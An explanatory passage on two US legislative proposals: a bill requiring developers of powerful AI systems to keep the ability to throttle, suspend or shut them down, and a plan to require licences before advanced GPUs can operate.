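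The AI Kill Switch Act is a separate proposal with a misleadingly similar name. It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026), from Congressman Ted Lieu's office. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the newly elected members take their seats. A developer could probably comply by controlling the servers that run its model, without changing the chips. Such a switch would not stop a stolen copy of the weights from running on someone else's accelerators.

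Congressman Bill Foster's plan is closer to what NVIDIA fears. According to Newsroom America, he intends to introduce a bill in the new year that would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs, and someone would have to verify the licence before a chip could connect. This would effectively give the chip an off-switch, because it couldn't run without permission. Foster would still have to decide who issues the licences, how long they last, and what happens to a hospital or a foreign customer when a renewal doesn't arrive.
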